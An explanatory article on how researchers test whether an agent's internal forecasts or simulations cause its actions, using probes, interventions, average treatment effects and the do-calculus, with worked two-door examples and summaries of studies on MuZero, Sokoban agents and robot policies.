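# Testing whether an agent's internal simulations cause its actions

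## What does it mean for an internal simulation to affect an action?

A neural network that plays a board game, steers a robot arm or operates software is an *agent*. It receives observations and chooses actions, which change what it observes next. Many agents also contain information about the future, such as where a box will end up or what a camera will show a second from now. An agent can have an accurate forecast without using it to choose an action. To test whether an agent uses its forecast, researchers change the forecast inside the network and measure whether the action changes too.

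A test is necessary because the same observation produces both the forecast and the action. Take a robot vacuum cleaner near the top of a staircase, with a network that turns its camera image into a motor command. Suppose a group of numbers inside the network accurately forecasts whether the robot is about to fall, and the robot always turns away in time. In every recording, the forecast of a fall and the turn occur together. But the image shows the edge of the top step, and training may have built separate routes from that edge to the forecast and to the turn. If so, an engineer could overwrite the forecast with "no fall" and the robot would still turn. The image is a *confounder*, a common cause that makes two things occur together although neither causes the other.

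### Prediction, simulation and counterfactual simulation

An *internal prediction* is a state inside a network that carries information about what will happen later. People make a similar prediction when they expect one more stair in the dark, and they mainly notice the expectation when the stair is missing. A prediction can be a single number and does not have to depict anything.

An *internal simulation* is a computation inside an agent that represents how events would unfold, step by step or in summary. For example, a person runs one when they imagine turning a sofa around the landing of a narrow staircase before lifting it.

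A *counterfactual simulation* is an internal simulation of what would follow from an action the agent may not take. A driver waiting to turn left across traffic imagines pulling out now, realises that the oncoming car would have to brake, and waits. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) also uses the example of a left turn across traffic. Waiting, creeping forward and accelerating each change what the other drivers do and what the waiting driver can see, so each action leads to a different future.

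People also run counterfactual simulations about the past. In *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition*, Gerstenberg (2024) lists three ingredients: a mental model that can generate events, an intervention on that model, and the ability to simulate the intervention's consequences. In the experiments he describes, participants watched two balls collide and judged whether ball A had caused ball B to go through a gate. Across 18 animations, their judgments correlated almost perfectly (r = 0.96) with a separate group's beliefs about what would have happened without ball A. Eye tracking also showed signs of the simulation as it happened. When the question was about causes, 27% of rapid eye movements landed near the path ball B would have taken on its own, compared with 8% when it was only about the outcome.

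Eye movements show that a simulation took place, but not that it shaped the judgement. A pair of clips in the same research provides stronger evidence that it did. Both clips showed the same collision, but in one an obstacle would have stopped ball B anyway, and participants judged that ball A had prevented a goal only in the other clip. However, the experimenters changed the scene, not the simulation itself. Researchers can change the simulation directly in an artificial network.

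A forecast of what the agent *will* do is different from a forecast of what would follow if it did something else, though the two are easy to confuse. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. For each square, they looked for two things inside the agent: the direction from which it will next step onto the square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Both depend on the agent's own behaviour, so the experimenters know the correct values only after the episode ends. A network could carry this information because another part of it has already chosen the route, in which case the forecast would record the decision without contributing to it.

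Comparing routes requires a model that supports planning. According to *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026), such a model must predict the state that will follow if the agent takes a given action in a given state, with the action supplied as an input rather than guessed from the agent's habits. Ordinary training on recorded experience can teach a network to do this if the network receives the full state, nothing hidden influences both the action and the outcome, and the recordings cover enough different actions. If those conditions fail, the network may predict the results of the agent's usual actions well but be wrong about all the others.

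### Layers, activations and probes

A network computes in stages called *layers*. Many networks split their input into *tokens*, which are pieces of words in a language model and image patches or short stretches of motion in a robot policy. An *activation* is the set of numbers the network computes at one place, such as one layer and one token, on one input. Some networks also carry a state forward in time and repeatedly run the same computation on it. Each run is a *recurrent step*. The Sokoban agent has three layers and goes through three recurrent steps per move, so there are nine places to look for a plan in each move.

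A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a quantity from a network's activations. A linear probe has the form ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the activation, W and b are learned numbers, and g converts the result into an answer. The smallest probes that Bush and colleagues trained take the 32 numbers the agent computes for one square and return one of five answers (up, down, left, right or never), which requires 160 weights. A probe that small is unlikely to compute the route itself. Bush and colleagues checked this by training probes of the same kind on the raw board, and these did far worse.

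### Agents that search a model and agents that predict unasked

In some agents the designers put the simulation there on purpose. The best-known case is MuZero, the game-playing system that Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. It learns three functions. A representation function turns the observations so far into a hidden state s⁰. A dynamics function takes a hidden state and a candidate action and returns a reward and the next hidden state:

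(rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

A prediction function then estimates, from each hidden state, which moves look promising and how well the game will go. Before every move, MuZero applies these functions to hypothetical sequences of actions, running 800 simulations per search in board games and 50 in Atari video games. The more often the search visits a move, the more likely MuZero is to pick it. Training optimizes only the accuracy of the reward, value and policy estimates, so the hidden states can summarize the game and need not correspond to the real board. The path from simulation to action is part of the design, and a programmer can point to it in the code.

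*Model-free* agents have no such component. They are trained to choose good actions, and any prediction inside them arises as a by-product. The Sokoban agent is model-free, and so is OpenVLA, a robot policy with seven billion parameters that was trained to imitate demonstrations, not to forecast. In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) trained probes on its activations that partly predicted how the network's encoding of the scene would change over the next 1, 3, 10 and 30 time steps.

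There is even a proof that sufficiently capable agents must learn to predict. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that pursues chains of up to n sub-goals in a finite, fully observable environment, and whose chance of success is always at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable. An investigator offers it either-or goals and records which option it pursues. From those choices alone the investigator can recover the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

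√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The bound is about 0.10 for chains of 50 sub-goals, a δ of 0.04 and a transition that happens half the time. It shrinks as the chains grow longer. But the same paper proves that when an agent's goals reach only one step ahead, its choices need not reveal anything about these probabilities.

An agent that learns in this way does not necessarily learn a simulator. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes explicit models, which roll out future states, from implicit ones, whose representations encode regularities such as object persistence and can guide behaviour without a rollout.

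### Three roles for a prediction

A prediction inside an agent may have no effect on its actions, may have helped only during training, or may influence an action when the agent chooses it.

A network can represent a quantity without using it to compute its output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a toy network that takes three numbers i, j and k. Its middle layer computes i + j, i + j + k, and k, and the output weights on these three values are 0, 1 and 0. A probe can read i + j off the middle layer without error, and i + j is relevant to the answer, but changing that middle-layer value doesn't change the output because its weight is 0. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, describe the general case, in which a network's internal state has two parts, Z₁ and Z₂. Z₁ contains a model of the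 world, but the rest of the network computes the output from Z₂ alone. They expect this to happen in practice too, because some linear map of a large activation will pick out some simple fact about the world whether or not the output depends on it.

Predictions that help only during training come in two kinds. In the first, the agent simulates in order to learn. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, distinguish *decision-time planning*, which uses a model to select actions, from *background planning*, which uses it to improve the policy. They compared variants of MuZero on eight tasks, scaling scores so that a randomly initialised policy gets 0% and full MuZero gets 100%. A variant that looked only one step ahead to generate its learning targets, and chose its actions without search, reached a median of 46.7%. A variant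 with full search during training and none afterwards reached 90.3%. Search at test time accounted for the rest, and it made a large difference in only two tasks, the board game Go and the swinging-pendulum problem Acrobot.

In the other kind, training the network to predict improves what it represents. A *world action model* (WAM) is a robot policy trained to predict future video together with actions. *Fast-WAM* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes one that trains on video prediction but generates no video when it acts. Even during training, a mask prevents the action tokens from drawing on the future video tokens. On RoboTwin, a set of more than 50 two-armed manipulation tasks in simulation, the policy succeeded in 91.8% of trials. Two variants that generated future video before or while acting scored 90.6% and 91.3%, and a variant trained without video prediction scored 83.8%.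 Training on video prediction therefore raised success by eight percentage points on these tasks, even though the policy didn't need to generate video when acting. The activations for the current camera frame could still contain a compressed forecast that influences the robot's actions. One agent may therefore contain predictions with different roles.

A simulation influences an action at the moment of choice if, with the observation held fixed, a different prediction would have led to a different action in at least some cases. For planning, Bush and colleagues also require that the agent form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. A simulation can influence actions without improving them. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) reports that in the Atari game Breakout, searching with the learned model did not beat the policy network on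 its own, even though the runs with search used simulated futures to choose every move.

How much a simulation affects an action can also vary with circumstances. *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compared matched robot policies with and without access to a predicted future at run time. The two performed almost equally on familiar tasks (97.75% with access, 96.85% without), but the gap was much larger when the camera, lighting or layout changed (67.72% with access, 53.75% without).

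### Why behaviour, accuracy and probes leave the role open

An agent can behave well whichever of the three roles its simulation plays. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero played Atari games well even when it took its moves straight from the policy network, and they suggest that by the end of training the policy had absorbed the benefits of search. Someone watching only the screen could not tell whether a given move came from a search or directly from a policy network trained on earlier searches. The theorem about general agents does not identify the simulation's role either. Richens and colleagues state that it establishes a world model in the policy, "not its specific use (e.g. for planning)".

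Accuracy measures how well a forecast matches later events, not whether the forecast affected the action. The vacuum cleaner's forecast of a fall would be just as accurate if nothing depended on it. The accuracy of forecasts about the agent's own behaviour is a particularly bad guide, because these forecasts become easiest to get right once the decision has already been made elsewhere in the network. An agent may also act badly exactly where it predicts badly without the prediction affecting the action, since a blurred image can spoil each separately.

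A probe can find a forecast in a network's activations even if the network never uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that activations can hold "leftover" information from earlier processing that later computation never accesses. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) examined recurrent networks that solve Sudoku and mazes. Probes could read many facts about the puzzle from the activations, but removing those facts had only a weak effect on the solutions, in some cases no larger than that of removing something at random. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image networks that count objects. Swapping final-layer tokens for tokens from another image did not change the answer, even though probes could read the count from them. Swapping tokens in the middle layers did change it, although probes found little trace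 of a count there.

OpenVLA's forecasts are in this position. To check that the probes were not doing the forecasting themselves, Molinari and colleagues compared probes trained on the network's activations with probes trained on its input embeddings, and the activation probes did better throughout. They think this ties the world model causally to what the network computes. But the link they describe is between the computation and the forecast, and even a better probe could not show whether the forecast affects how the arm moves. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which researchers then have to confirm by other means, chiefly by intervening on the network. If an intervention changes only the forecast while the camera image stays the same, the image cannot explain a change in what the robot does.

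## How do interventions and average treatment effects express the question?

Overwriting an agent's forecast while keeping the camera image the same is what the computer scientist Judea Pearl calls an *intervention*. An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside, overriding whatever normally determines it. Pearl writes do(X = x) for "set X to x". This notation lets researchers state exactly what a test of an agent's forecast measures and work out which agents the test can distinguish.

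Seeing that a variable has some value is different from setting it to that value. *Epidemiology, genetic epidemiology and Mendelian randomisation* gives the example of stained fingers. Stains help to predict lung cancer because smoking causes both, but cleaning someone's fingers would not change their risk. In symbols, Pr(cancer | stains) differs from Pr(cancer | no stains), while Pr(cancer | do(stains)) equals Pr(cancer | do(no stains)). In the vacuum cleaner example, the camera image was the common cause, as smoking is here.

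### Structural causal models

A *structural causal model* gives every variable an equation that computes it from its direct causes. Raghavan and Bareinboim, in *Counterfactual Realizability and Decision-Making*, define one as a set of observable variables, a set of unobservable background variables with a probability distribution over them, and one function for each observable variable. For an agent with observation O, internal prediction P and action A, the equations are

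O = U_O

P = f_P(O)

A = f_A(O, P, U_A)

U_O stands for whatever determined the scene, and U_A for the random number the agent uses to pick among its options. Drawing an arrow from each cause to its effect gives O → P, P → A and O → A. O is a confounder because it affects both P and A. An agent uses its prediction if f_A depends on P, that is, if the arrow P → A belongs in the graph.

The intervention do(P = p) replaces the second equation with P = p and leaves the other equations unchanged. This removes every arrow into P on the diagram (Beretta, 2026, *Towards Realistic Models of Change*). The observation still affects the action through O → A, but it no longer affects the prediction, so it can't make prediction and action vary together.

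Neural networks fit this framework unusually well because a network's equations are the program itself and a researcher can change any of them, whereas in most sciences the equations are a hypothesis about the world. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes a network as a structural causal model with no internal randomness, so the input and the intervention together determine every activation and the output.

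*A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (Wu and Wang, 2026) lists, among the notation's standard assumptions, that a treatment comes in only one version. This may not hold for a prediction inside a network, which may be spread over thousands of numbers, so many different edits could count as setting it to "the robot will fall". The notation is easier to understand if P is a single switch.

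### Three agents with identical logs

A trap is behind one of two doors, each equally likely. Let O = 1 if the trap is behind the right door and O = 0 if it is behind the left. The agent's internal prediction P always matches O. Let A = 1 if the agent goes left and A = 0 if it goes right. The agent wants to avoid the trap, so it should go left when the trap is on the right.

Three agents choose their doors differently:

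- The *prediction-only agent* goes left with probability 0.1 + 0.8P.
- The *observation-only agent* goes left with probability 0.1 + 0.8O.
- The *mixed agent* goes left with probability 0.1 + 0.6P + 0.2O.

The three agents look the same in the logs. Whenever P = 1, O is also 1 and each agent goes left with probability 0.9, while whenever P = 0, that probability is 0.1. The logged difference in the probability of going left is therefore 0.8 for all three agents.

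The *average treatment effect* (ATE) of the prediction on the action is the difference between two interventions:

ATE = E[A | do(P = 1)] − E[A | do(P = 0)]

E stands for the average over episodes. Because the intervention cuts the arrow from O to P, the trap is behind either door half the time whatever value the researcher gives to P, and each term is an average over both positions:

E[A | do(P = p)] = ½ E[A | P = p, O = 1] + ½ E[A | P = p, O = 0]

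When P is set to 1, the mixed agent goes left with probability 0.9 if the trap is on the right and 0.7 if it is on the left, which averages 0.8. When P is set to 0, the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.1, which average 0.2. The ATE is therefore 0.6. The observation-only agent goes left half the time under either setting, so its ATE is 0.

| Agent | Difference in the logs | Goes left when P is set to 1 | Goes left when P is set to 0 | ATE |
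|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-only | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Observation-only | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Mixed | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

More logs would not distinguish the agents, because they would contain only the same two of the four combinations of O and P. The agents differ only in the other two, where the prediction is wrong, and the intervention creates those combinations. In the mixed agent, the remaining 0.2 of the logged difference comes from the observation's direct effect on the action.

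Trained agents can be just as hard to tell apart by watching them. In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020) placed two agents in a T-shaped maze with a reward pill at one end. The pill was always on the left when the floor was sand and on the right when it was grass. One agent had trained only in mazes of that kind, the other in mazes with every combination of floor and pill position. When the pill was on the left, both went left with probability 0.996. The researchers then moved the pill at random without changing the floor. With the pill set to the left, the agent with varied training still went left with probability 0.996, but the other did so with probability 0.536. Their results give an ATE of the pill's position on going left of about 0.99 for the agent with varied training and about 0.01 for the other, which was following the floor.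 Déletang and colleagues changed only the maze, not the agents' internal states, though they note that the same method allows internal edits.

### How an average can hide an effect

An ATE of zero doesn't show that an agent ignores its prediction. Suppose that in half of the episodes the prediction-only agent must reach the trap instead of avoiding it. In those episodes it goes left with probability 0.1 when P = 1 and 0.9 when P = 0. The effect of the prediction on going left is +0.8 when the agent avoids the trap and −0.8 when it seeks the trap. Over all episodes the ATE is 0, the same as for an agent that never uses P.

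The result also depends on the mixture of episodes. If the agent seeks the trap in only a quarter of them, the ATE is 0.4, although nothing about the agent has changed. Because such a score is an average over both inputs and interventions, Asiaee asks researchers to state the distribution of each alongside it. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that if changing an activation makes a language model refuse more requests, the experiment supports a claim about refusal under the conditions tested, but does not show that the same edit would work on new kinds of prompt.

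One remedy is to compute the effect separately for each goal G:

E[A | do(P = 1), G = g] − E[A | do(P = 0), G = g]

This gives +0.8 for avoiding the trap and −0.8 for seeking it. It works if the researcher knows which variable reverses the effect and can record it.

Another remedy is to change the outcome from whether the agent went left to whether it took the door favoured by its goal and the edited prediction together. If the agent seeks the trap and the edit puts the trap on the right, the favoured door is the one on the right. The prediction-only agent takes the favoured door with probability 0.9, and would take the same door with probability 0.1 if the prediction had the opposite value. The effect is 0.8 for both goals, so the effects don't cancel. For an observation-only agent, the effect is still 0 because its choice of door doesn't respond to the edit. The method depends on the researcher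 being right about what the prediction implies. If an agent used its prediction in an unforeseen way, the measured effect could be zero or negative.

An intervention on a language model often has opposite effects on different inputs. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) studied *steering*, which means adding a chosen vector to an activation to push the network towards representing something. They ran a model with and without the vector on test questions from 36 datasets, each about one kind of behaviour, and measured how far the vector moved the model towards the intended answer. All seven of their methods for computing vectors moved the model towards that answer on average, but in about a third of individual cases the vector moved it away. That share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset. An earlier study,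 *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), found many datasets in which steering moved the model the wrong way on almost half of the inputs.

These vectors targeted traits and attitudes, not forecasts, but the arithmetic is the same. Part of the cause seems to be a hidden condition, like the goal in the two-door example. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), the models are biased towards certain answer tokens, such as "A" over "B" or "Yes" over "No", even when the training examples for the vector are balanced. A researcher who suspects this can report the effect separately for each answer format. Otherwise, they can at least report the share of cases in which the effect was positive, negative or absent.

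### Effects on a single case

In medicine those shares can't be measured, because a patient either takes a drug or doesn't, and nobody sees both outcomes. The fundamental constraint of experimentation, as Raghavan and Bareinboim call it, is that a unit, such as one patient, can go through a given causal mechanism at most once. Giving the patient an antidote and trying again doesn't remove the constraint, since the patient may have built up a tolerance.

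If 90% of patients recover with a drug and 10% recover without it, the ATE is 0.8. The drug may cure 80% of people and harm nobody, or it may cure 90% and harm the other 10%, who would have recovered without it. As Wu and Wang explain, a randomised trial shows the distribution of outcomes with and without the treatment, but not how the two outcomes pair up within one person. Beretta uses a drug that harms some patients to show that a treatment that is right on average can be wrong for an individual patient.

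A researcher can run the same trained network as often as they like. Two runs with the same weights, input and *random seed* (the number that starts the random-number generator) differ only in what the researcher edits. Déletang and colleagues wrote the agent and the environment as deterministic functions of a seed, so their simulator could rewind an episode to any step, change one thing and continue from there.

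Suppose the mixed agent in the two-door example draws a random number U between 0 and 1 and goes left if U is below 0.1 + 0.6P + 0.2O. In an episode where the trap is on the right and U = 0.5, the threshold is 0.9, so the agent goes left. When the researcher reruns the episode with P set to 0, the threshold drops to 0.3 and the agent goes right, so the prediction caused it to go left in the original episode. In another episode with U = 0.2, the agent would have gone left either way.

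Reruns can also show whether an action would have happened but for the prediction, which is a test lawyers use for causes. The prediction was necessary in two thirds (0.6 out of 0.9) of the episodes in which the trap was on the right and the mixed agent went left. The share is eight ninths for the prediction-only agent and zero for the observation-only agent. Wu and Wang say that randomisation alone cannot determine this quantity, the *probability of necessary causation*.

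The answer depends on how the agent turns random numbers into actions. A prediction-only agent could go left for U below 0.9 when P = 1, and for U of 0.9 or more when P = 0. Its action probabilities and its ATE of 0.8 would be the same as before, but changing P would now change the action in every episode, and in a tenth of them the change would go the opposite way, as with the harmful drug. Researchers who report effects on sampled actions should therefore keep the agent's own sampling procedure. They can also compare the action probabilities before sampling, which gives an effect for each input and needs no seed.

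If a network can be rerun, we can find out what it would have output for the same prompt under an intervention nobody performed by performing that intervention. Joshi and colleagues hold that claims about such outputs "remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision", which, taken literally, is too pessimistic for these networks. Their worry has more force when it concerns what the edit means. A rerun shows what follows from changing certain numbers, but not whether those numbers were the prediction.

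Rerunning an episode also requires access to the agent and a way to reset its environment. Déletang and colleagues worked through a case in which an analyst has one recording of an unknown agent taking a red pill, and wants to know which pill it would have taken if a different gate had been open. Because the analyst couldn't reset the episode, they had to assume that the agent resembled one of two others they had trained, one to collect red pills and the other to collect green ones. Under that assumption, the agent would have taken a red pill with probability 0.992, but nobody could test this on the agent itself. With a robot in a real kitchen, a partial rerun is possible. Its engineers can't restore the kitchen exactly, but they can save a camera frame and rerun the network on it to see which motor command it would have issued.

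Finding some effect in a network is usually not enough. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) points out that intervening on single neurons reveals a causal link to every neuron downstream, which only reproduces the network's wiring diagram. The paper therefore fixes the observed values from one case and tests whether changing one neuron's value would have significantly changed another's. In tests of whether predictions affect actions, too, the informative results are the effect's size and frequency.

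### Which outcome to measure

The size of an effect depends on what the researcher counts as the action. The simplest choice is the option to which the agent gives the highest probability, but this measure rounds effects up to 1 or down to 0. In the two-door example, changing P always reverses the mixed agent's most likely door. The probability of going left falls from 0.9 to 0.3 when the trap is on the right, and rises from 0.1 to 0.7 when it is on the left. The measured effect is therefore 1, the same as for the prediction-only agent. An agent with the weights swapped goes left with probability 0.1 + 0.2P + 0.6O. Its prediction has an ATE of 0.2, but changing P never reverses its most likely door, so the measured effect is 0, the same as for an agent that ignores P.

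In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found this sensitivity in a language model that moves through a grid drawn in text. They stopped the model partway through its written reasoning, made it choose one of four directions, and recorded the probability of each. When they added a sentence asserting that its second choice was correct, the most likely direction switched to that choice in every case where the probability of the move it finally made was still below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability had reached 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the top choice 9.6% of the time. The number of switches thus depends on how settled the decision already was as well as on the strength of the intervention.

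The same experiments show why the direction of a change matters. Okcu and colleagues distinguished between changing the agent's action at all and changing it to the intended action. Adding a vector associated with a direction of movement produced the intended move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random vector of equal size. Without the random comparison, the 3.6% might have been mistaken for a small effect.

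Action probabilities can show effects that leave the top choice unchanged. Many researchers instead use *logits*, the scores a network computes just before converting them to probabilities. The difference between two options' logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Logits still change measurably when a probability is close to 0 or 1, but they can make a negligible change in behaviour look large. For example, the same increase of 2.4 in the logit difference raises a probability from 0.5 to 0.92, but from 0.9 to only 0.99.

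Some studies rescale the result. They copy activations from one run into another and ask how much of the difference between the two runs the copy restores. With g for the chosen score, Asiaee writes this as

recovery = (g_patched − g_original) / (g_source − g_original)

For the two-door agents, a researcher can copy P from an episode with the trap on the right into one with the trap on the left, and use the probability of going left as the score. Recovery is 1 for the prediction-only agent, 0 for the observation-only agent and 0.75 for the mixed agent, since (0.7 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75. Asiaee's version sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. This simplifies the statistics, but it treats a case that moved the wrong way as one that didn't move, which hides the reversals that Braun and colleagues found.

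Task success seems the most natural measure, but it is the easiest to misread. If success means avoiding the trap, the prediction-only agent succeeds half the time whether P is set to 1 or 0, because each setting is right in half of the episodes. The ATE of P on success is therefore zero, even though the agent relies on nothing but P. The experiment has to compare true predictions with false ones. When the prediction is false instead of true, success falls from 0.9 to 0.1 for the prediction-only agent and from 0.9 to 0.3 for the mixed agent, and stays at 0.9 for the observation-only agent. Even so, a fall in success may only mean that the edit damaged the network, since an edit that made any of these agents choose at random would lower its success to 0.5. Success well below 0.5, as with the prediction-only and mixed agents, is stronger evidence that the agent uses the prediction, because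 an agent does that badly only if it acts on the false prediction.

When actions unfold over time, a researcher can compare the two runs step by step. *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations* (2026) does this for movement commands in a simulator. For each of 100 trajectories, it rebuilds the same state at step 50, then sets a command to a value within the range of the training data in one run and to zero in the other. It averages the differences in the resulting motion at each of the next 25 steps, which cover one second. The same design would work for an edited prediction and would show whether an effect grows or the agent corrects itself after the first step.

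Whatever the outcome, the average needs enough cases behind it. For a score between 0 and 1, Asiaee gives a simple bound: to estimate the mean to within ε with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to test

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

cases drawn at random. A margin of 0.05 with 95% confidence takes 738 cases. A difference between two action probabilities can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, which doubles the range and raises the number to 2,952. The bound holds only if the researcher fixes n in advance. Someone who checks the result repeatedly and stops when it looks good needs wider intervals, and Asiaee supplies a version that stays valid at every check.

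## When is the do-calculus needed if every activation can be set by hand?

A researcher with full access to a network usually doesn't need the *do-calculus*, a set of three rules for working out the effect of an intervention from data in which nobody intervened. Epidemiologists need such rules because they can't make people smoke, but a researcher who has a network's weights can overwrite the prediction and rerun the network. Pearl (2012) explains in *The Do-Calculus Revisited* that anyone who has all of a model's equations and the distribution of its background variables can compute the effect of an intervention directly.

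The rules of the do-calculus are useful when the researcher can't access the network's internals or has only recordings of them. They also show why recordings of most networks can't reveal whether a prediction affects an action, though recordings of an agent that samples its predictions sometimes can.

### The three rules

The rules apply to a graph of causes and effects, such as O → P, P → A and O → A. Each rule permits one change to an expression containing "do", provided that no open path connects certain variables in an altered copy of the graph. A path is any chain of arrows, whichever way they point. Conditioning on a variable (looking only at cases where it has a given value) closes any path through it, unless two arrows on the path meet head to head there, as they do at A in P → A ← O. That path is closed unless we condition on A or on anything A affects. For example, rain and a sprinkler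 may be unrelated, but if the grass is wet and it hasn't rained, the sprinkler was probably on.

In the rules below, the researcher has already set X to x and observed W = w. Y is the outcome, and Z is the variable each rule applies to.

Rule 1 drops an irrelevant observation:

P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w)

It holds if, after the deletion of all arrows into X, conditioning on X and W closes every path between Z and Y.

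Rule 2 replaces an intervention with an observation:

P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w)

It holds if conditioning on X and W closes every path between Z and Y once all arrows into X and out of Z are deleted. The remaining paths all have an arrow pointing into Z, and Pearl calls them *back-door* paths. If they are all closed, observing Z = z gives the same distribution for Y as setting Z to z.

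Rule 3 drops an intervention that has no effect:

P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w)

It holds if conditioning on X and W closes every path between Z and Y once all arrows into X and Z are deleted. However, if any variable in Z affects W by a route that doesn't pass through X, the arrows into that variable must stay in place for this check.

A derivation succeeds when no "do" is left, because ordinary data can then supply every term. Pearl (1995) published the rules in *Causal diagrams for empirical research* without knowing whether they were sufficient. Two proofs in 2006 showed that they are, so if no sequence of the rules removes every "do", the graph and the data do not determine the effect.

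### The back-door formula

Suppose an analyst has logs of O, P and A and wants the effect of the prediction on the action. The first step is to split the probability by observation, where Σₒ means a sum over all observations:

P(a | do(p)) = Σₒ P(a | do(p), o) P(o | do(p))

Rule 3 turns P(o | do(p)) into P(o) because, without the arrow from O to P, the only path between them is P → A ← O, which is closed. In the two-door example, this means overwriting the agent's forecast doesn't move the trap.

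Rule 2 turns P(a | do(p), o) into P(a | p, o). Without the arrow from P to A, the only path between them is P ← O → A, and conditioning on O closes it. The result is the *back-door formula*:

P(a | do(p)) = Σₒ P(a | p, o) P(o)

This is the same average over trap positions that gave the effects of 0.8, 0 and 0.6 for the two-door agents. There, the probabilities P(a | p, o) came from the agents' equations, but an analyst who has only logs must estimate them from episodes in which p and o occurred together.

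### Why the formula fails in a deterministic network

In most networks, many of those episodes never happen, because each observation always produces the same prediction. When the trap is behind the left door (O = 0), the two-door agents always have P = 0. But the formula for do(P = 1) contains P(a | P = 1, O = 0), the frequency of action a in episodes where P = 1 and O = 0, and there are no such episodes.

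The formula requires *positivity*, meaning that P(p | o) is above zero for every observation that occurs. *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies* (Chen and Darwiche, 2024) discusses a three-variable case with the same formula. The data determine the effect if positivity holds, but otherwise models that fit the graph and produce the same data can give different effects, as the three two-door agents do. Chen and Darwiche also point out that positivity can contradict the assumption that a variable is a function of its causes. The two always contradict each other for a prediction that can take more than one value.

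The three rules include no check for this. *Revisiting the General Identifiability Problem* (Kivva, Mokhtarian and colleagues, 2022) constructs two models in which two treatments always copy the same hidden coin flip and therefore never differ. Both models produce the same data, but if a researcher sets the treatments to different values, the two outcomes match with probability 4/9 in one model and 5/9 in the other. (The paper gives these as the probabilities that both outcomes are 0, but its equations give them as the probabilities that the outcomes are equal.) Algorithms based on the do-calculus still classify the effect as determined by the data and return a formula that conditions on an event of probability zero. *On Identifiability of Conditional Causal Effects* (2023) traces the problem to derivations that cancel a probability from both sides of an equation, which is valid only if that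 probability isn't zero.

Research on text has the same problem. *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (2022) considers the effect of a message's tone. The words determine whether a message is polite, so once an analyst adjusts for the whole text, the probability of politeness is always 0 or 1.

One solution is to adjust for less information. Suppose a robot's camera image affects its action only through the forecast and the distance to the wall. The analyst can then adjust for the distance instead of the whole image, because two images may show the same distance and still lead to different forecasts. *Addressing an extreme positivity violation* (2025) uses this kind of adjustment in medicine, for patients whose characteristics rule out one of the treatments. In a network, the analyst would have to know that the image doesn't affect the action in any other way,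 and someone with enough access to check that could probably run the intervention instead.

### Sampled predictions as natural experiments

Positivity can hold if the agent samples its prediction, because the same observation can then lead to different predictions. For example, some robot policies turn random noise into an imagined video, and a language model that reasons in writing samples its text one token at a time. The equation for the prediction becomes P = f_P(O, U_P), where U_P is the noise.

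Suppose the two-door agents keep the same action rules, but their forecasts are now right only 80% of the time, with errors at random. The logs then contain all four combinations of forecast and trap position.

| Agent | Difference in the logs | Difference after back-door adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction-only | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Observation-only | 0.48 | 0 |
| Mixed | 0.72 | 0.6 |

The unadjusted difference is still misleading. The observation-only agent goes left in 74% of the episodes with P = 1 and 26% of those with P = 0, because its forecast usually matches the trap's position. The back-door formula compares episodes with the same trap position and recovers the correct effect for each agent without editing the network.

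A researcher who can run the agent can hold the observation fixed, sample many predictions and compare the actions that follow. The randomness in sampling then determines the prediction, as a coin flip determines the treatment in a randomised trial. Raghavan and Bareinboim note that a randomising device removes confounding by design, since a patient's hidden traits can't influence which treatment the device assigns.

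This comparison fails if the noise in the forecast also affects the action by another route. Suppose the observation-only agent draws a random number U between 0 and 1 and uses it twice. It forecasts a trap on the right if U is below 0.2 + 0.6O, and goes left if U is below 0.1 + 0.8O. The forecast is still right 80% of the time and has no influence on the action. But when the trap is on the right, the agent goes left in every episode with P = 1 and in half of those with P = 0. When the trap is on the left, it goes left in half of the episodes with P = 1 and in none of those with P = 0. The back-door formula therefore gives an effect of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, although the true effect is 0.

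If the forecast and the action used separate random numbers, the result would be 0 again. Researchers can check the code for shared noise. They can also intervene by saving a sampled prediction and inserting it into runs that use fresh noise everywhere else.

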